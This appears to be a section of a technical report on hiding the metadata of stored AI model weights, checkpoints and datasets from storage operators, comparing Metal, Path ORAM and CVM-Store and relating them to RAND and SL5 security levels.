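Metal is fast enough for some of the small files that developers store alongside models. The four examples in the table use Metal's speed for 64 KB files. The adapter is the rank-16 one described earlier, and the other sizes are assumptions.

| File | Size | Accesses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| List of 10,000 permissions | 500 KB | 8 | 29 seconds |
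| Evaluation set of 1,000 questions | 2 MB | 31 | 1.9 minutes |
| Customer adapter | 65.5 MB | 1,000 | 1 hour |

An hour is too long for a server that has to load an adapter when a customer sends a request, but it might be acceptable for delivering the adapter to a customer's own machine.

If the collection is small, the owner can hide which file someone wants more simply, by encrypting each file with a different key and letting everyone download the full set. A thousand decryption keys take up only 32 KB. Metal is more useful when the collection is large and each user needs only a little of it. At the 17 MB/s that Chen and Popa measured between the user and the servers, downloading their entire test store of 64 KB files would take more than an hour, compared with 3.62 seconds to fetch one file through Metal.

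Metal hides which key a customer fetches, but if the customer then downloads the matching model from ordinary storage, the storage operator can see which model it was. *Peer2PIR* (2024) describes a similar problem in IPFS, a network in which people fetch files from one another's computers. Even if the download is private, a person's search for someone who has the file can reveal which file they want.

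The developer could avoid this by sending every customer encrypted copies of all the models in advance. Each customer would then need to fetch only a key, and the storage operator couldn't tell which model the key was for. With five models the size of the example, each customer would have to store about 706 GB and might never be able to read most of it.

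## Which protections suit weights and datasets, and whether they are worth the cost

The example model would take more than a month to load through Metal and about six hours through Path ORAM, so developers need something faster for weights. CVM-Store, the storage system that Sommer and colleagues built for confidential virtual machines, is the best fit so far. It handles large files at close to full disk speed, and developers can pack and read the files differently to hide some of the metadata it exposes.

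### CVM-Store: protection at the speed of the disk

Ordinary disk encryption considerably slows a confidential virtual machine's reads from storage. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, a drive delivered 13.41 GB/s to a normal virtual machine but only 6.56 GB/s to a confidential one, mainly because data had to pass through shared memory. With LUKS decrypting the data, the speed fell to 4.10 GB/s, so the example model would take 34 seconds to load. With dm-verity, a Linux tool that checks read-only data against a hash tree, the speed was 2.53 GB/s.

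Neither the disk nor a modern cipher is slow by itself. Much of the delay comes from making each wait for the other, so CVM-Store runs them at the same time:

1. To save a file, the virtual machine encrypts one piece straight into the shared memory, which avoids a separate copying step.
2. While the disk collects that piece, the processor encrypts the next one.
3. To load a file, the virtual machine requests several pieces at once and decrypts those that have arrived while the disk delivers the rest.

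Turning this overlap off made the test take 70 to 76 percent longer. Replacing CVM-Store's fast cipher, AEGIS-128X4, with the more common AES-256-GCM added 19 to 21 percent. With the full design, encryption, integrity checks and rollback protection together added less than 1 percent.

CVM-Store also saves work by making finished files read-only. A system that protects editable data with a hash tree has to update the tree after every write. CVM-Store's file system builds each file's tree only once, while writing the file, from tags the cipher already produces. Changing the file means saving a new one, which gets a new random starting value. Two versions of a model therefore have no encrypted blocks in common, even if the developer changed only a few layers, whereas AES-XTS can produce identical encrypted blocks for the unchanged parts.

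CVM-Store detects old copies by recording the top of each hash tree in an index tied to an outside counter. It groups writes into short periods called epochs and updates the counter once per epoch. Updating the counter after every operation slowed the tests by 7.3 to 9.7 percent with a simulated network delay of 5 milliseconds. The slowdown for files was about 2.5 percent with epochs of 281 milliseconds. A host that crashes the machine can destroy the most recent writes, but can't restore anything older than the last confirmed epoch. Whoever runs the counter can see when updates arrive, so a developer who wants to hide a training timetable should run it in-house.

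For files and other objects of 64 MB or more, one processor core wrote within about 1 percent of the disk's raw speed and read within 1 to 19 percent of it. Files of at least 256 MB loaded at 13.0 to 13.3 GiB/s. At that speed, the example model would load in about 10 seconds. CVM-Store saved a 105 GB checkpoint of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version at about 6.5 GB/s, as fast as the ordinary Linux file system ext4 and 17 percent faster than Rollbaccine. It loaded the checkpoint at 11.5 GB/s, within 2.3 percent of both.

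CVM-Store is much worse with small files. In a simulated mail server, it ran at 29 percent of ext4's speed. Programs also have to use CVM-Store's own library instead of ordinary file commands, and the virtual machine needs a modified Linux kernel and usually a drive to itself. A company that runs its own model servers could probably accept this, but it would be a lot of work for someone who just wants to store a few fine-tunes.

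Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that the host can still see file sizes, the number of stored objects and the pattern of reads and writes. The disk stores each file's size in readable form. An operator who saw their 105 GB test checkpoint and assumed 14 bytes per parameter would estimate 7.5 billion parameters, close to the true 8 billion. The researchers suggest that oblivious techniques could hide the access pattern with some loss of speed, but didn't build this.

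### A low-cost arrangement for weights

A developer can reduce this exposure with six fairly simple measures. Nobody appears to have tested them together, so the times below are calculations, mostly from CVM-Store's measured speeds.

**Encrypted names and headers.** Random file names and encrypted headers hide what a model is for, how far its training has progressed and the shape of every tensor. The developer should choose new names for each version, because otherwise the operator can follow a file through its history. BFS, a file system from Burke and colleagues, keeps names and folders inside trusted hardware and gives the host only encrypted blocks of equal size. It ran up to 2.2 times as fast as an encrypted version of NFS, a standard network file system, in small tests, and took less than twice as long in most larger ones. BFS does not try to prevent traffic analysis, so the host can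 still count the blocks that arrive.

Packing all the shards into one file padded to a standard length, such as 1 TB, hides their number and the model's size from someone who copies the disk. But if a server reads only the first 141 GB, anyone watching the reads learns the model's size. To prevent this, the server has to read the full 1 TB and discard the padding, which takes 70 seconds on CVM-Store's disk instead of 10. Over a network at 1 GB/s, reading it all takes 17 minutes instead of less than two and a half, which could be too slow for a service that needs to add servers quickly.

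Containers add much more overhead for checkpoints. A container large enough for a 500-billion-parameter model at 14 bytes per parameter would be 7 TB. Saving one every hour would write 168 TB a day, compared with 23.7 TB for the example model's checkpoints without containers.

Reading the whole file in order hides which parts of the model the software needs, but not when servers start or how many there are. Large models often run on several machines, each of which may load only its own part. If eight machines each read a different eighth of the file, the storage operator can see how the developer divides the model. The developer can prevent this by having every machine read the whole file, at eight times the traffic.

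A cache in protected memory prevents further disk reads after the first load. The server should load everything into it at startup. If the server fetches customer adapters only on request, a malicious host could keep restarting the machine and watch which adapters it fetches each time. A 64 GB search index would take less than 5 seconds to load, so the main drawback is the memory it uses. A cache doesn't stop an attacker who shares the processor, a threat that Sommer and colleagues also leave out of scope.

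**Scheduled transfers.** The developer could upload a newly encrypted container every Sunday, whether or not the model has changed, and have the servers load it at a fixed time. The operator then couldn't tell which week brought a new release. A 1 TB container would mean uploading 52 TB a year, which is small for such a company. But an urgent fix would have to wait up to a week, or an off-schedule upload would reveal that something had happened. Crashes and rises in demand also force servers to load the container at unplanned times, so the schedule hides releases better than it hides use.

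**Storage the developer owns** removes the outside operator, although the developer's own staff and any intruder can still see the signals. It is most useful for secret checkpoints, because containers and dummy writes are expensive for checkpoints. It is less useful for finished weights, which usually have to go to rented machines anyway.

For a finished model, the first four measures together add about a minute to each start on a fast local disk and use most of a terabyte of extra storage. That overhead is reasonable for hiding an unannounced model, but wasted on an open model or a full fine-tune of one, since the size is already public. To protect against an active operator, the developer also needs CVM-Store's integrity checks and counter, or an authenticated disk header with similar protection.

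Datasets are also written only once, and CVM-Store read files in a simulated training job 48 percent faster than ext4. If a developer mixes the sources into equal shards, the operator can still see the total size. A developer with 60 TB of tokens could add 20 TB of dummy shards, which the training software would read and discard. Storage and reading would increase by a third, and the operator would overestimate the amount of training data by a third.

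### Is the metadata worth protecting?

Some researchers clearly prioritise preventing theft of the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. A thief's main remaining expense is running the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret because an engineer can remember it and many employees need to know it. Jain and colleagues likewise argue that for many companies the trained model is the entire product.

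Neither publication discusses the value of storage metadata. They could support an argument that hiding a parameter count makes little sense while thieves can still take the parameters, though no named source makes it. RAND's report shows that outsiders often learn such figures anyway. It cites an online interview for its estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and an industry newsletter for the rumour that the training data exceeded 10 TB. These are loose estimates, and an operator with exact file lengths would know much more.

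Many developers may also have more basic problems. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A company where this happens should fix it before padding anything.

On the other side, Burke and colleagues call both file data and metadata "high-yield targets", though they mean files in general. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack the know-how behind AI systems and warns that someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. So a small disclosure can be valuable. Again, no named source makes the more specific claim that file sizes and timings expose unreleased models and training progress, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

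Public information about models may become less useful. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the most advanced models to get more of their value from internal research than from customers. Outsiders can time a public model's answers and compare its prices, but they can't do either with a model used only inside the company. Its storage traffic might be one of the few signs that it exists.

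Metadata can also help a thief choose what to steal, because file sizes show which copy is quickest to take. At 100 megabits per second, a full checkpoint of the example model would take 22 hours to copy, the finished weights about three hours, and the 38.6 GB compressed version of a similar model 51 minutes. The thief would still need the key to decrypt the copy. RAND advises developers who set limits on outgoing data to assume that thieves will want a 4-bit copy.

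RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server to set off an alarm when someone opens it, although many experts doubt that such traps work. A thief who can see storage records might notice that no server ever loads the fake.

The theft-first view seems right that spending should go first to preventing theft. Stolen weights stay useful to a thief for much longer than a parameter count that the developer may publish next month. But random file names and whole-file reads take so few resources that a developer can use them and still protect the keys. Expensive measures such as disguising months of checkpoints are hard to justify unless the storage operator is a rival or might be working for one.

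### What security guidance covers

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table lists the report's main measures for stored weights. The last column is an inference about metadata, which these measures aren't meant to protect.

| Level | Main storage measures | Effect on who sees the metadata |
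|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption and a log of access | None |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption, managed keys, weights only on servers | Removes copies on laptops |
| SL3 | A few central locations, on machines that no other organisation uses | Removes other customers |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Removes the ordinary cloud provider |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network | Leaves mainly insiders and intruders |

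RAND doesn't mention hiding file names, sizes or dates in its storage measures for the first four security levels (SLs) or in its summary of the fifth. The closest measures are adding noise and time delays at SL5 to prevent side-channel attacks, and treating details of the security system as sensitive at SL4. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation that SL4 requires. It also puts the confidentiality of training data outside the report's scope, so a developer can't rely on these levels to protect a dataset.

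The levels also create new metadata, because from SL1 upward the developer logs which account opened the weights and when. SL4 adds hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, but this wouldn't stop an intruder from reading them. A developer who hides access patterns from the storage operator should therefore not keep a readable copy of the log on the operator's machines.

Thiergart and colleagues' standard, published as a first draft in March 2026, builds on RAND's fifth security level. It puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave is confined to one building, and transfers too large for its limited connection travel on encrypted physical media. A fully encrypted drive of standard capacity would hide how much data it holds, much as a fixed-size container does, though a courier could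 still count the drives.

The draft's controls on keys, encrypted connections and isolation don't cover file names, sizes or dates. A later version might cover these details, since this one deals only with measures that take years to prepare. The draft extends NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and quotes its advice on preventing theft, which includes comparing the volume and type of traffic with what the defender expects. The advice treats traffic patterns as a way to catch thieves and doesn't cover hiding those patterns from a storage provider. A fixed transfer schedule could hide the patterns and also help catch thieves, because any large transfer outside the schedule would stand out.

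### Protections for each attacker and asset

In the table, "weights of public size" means open models and full fine-tunes of them. Every row assumes the owner keeps the keys and encrypts the data before it reaches the operator. Each column adds to the protections in the columns to its left, because an operator who colludes with a customer might also tamper with the data.

| Asset | Snapshot observer | Persistent observer | Active operator | Operator colluding with a customer |
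|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of public size | Random names and a new key for each version | Whole-file reads at startup, then a cache in protected memory | Checked disk header, integrity tree, and an approved hash or outside counter | No deduplication across customers |
| Secret checkpoints | Fixed-size containers, newly encrypted at each save | Storage the developer owns, or full-size transfers on a schedule | Checked disk header, integrity tree and outside counter | No outside accounts on the same storage |
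| Datasets | Sources mixed before upload and packed into equal shards, with dummy shards to disguise the total | Mixing done out of the operator's sight, and every shard read in a fixed order | Integrity tree and outside counter, so that deleted records can't return | Contributed files kept apart until mixing |
| Retrieval indexes | A fully encrypted disk of fixed size | The whole index in protected memory, or oblivious RAM if it doesn't fit | Integrity tree and outside counter | Separate indexes for outside and internal documents |
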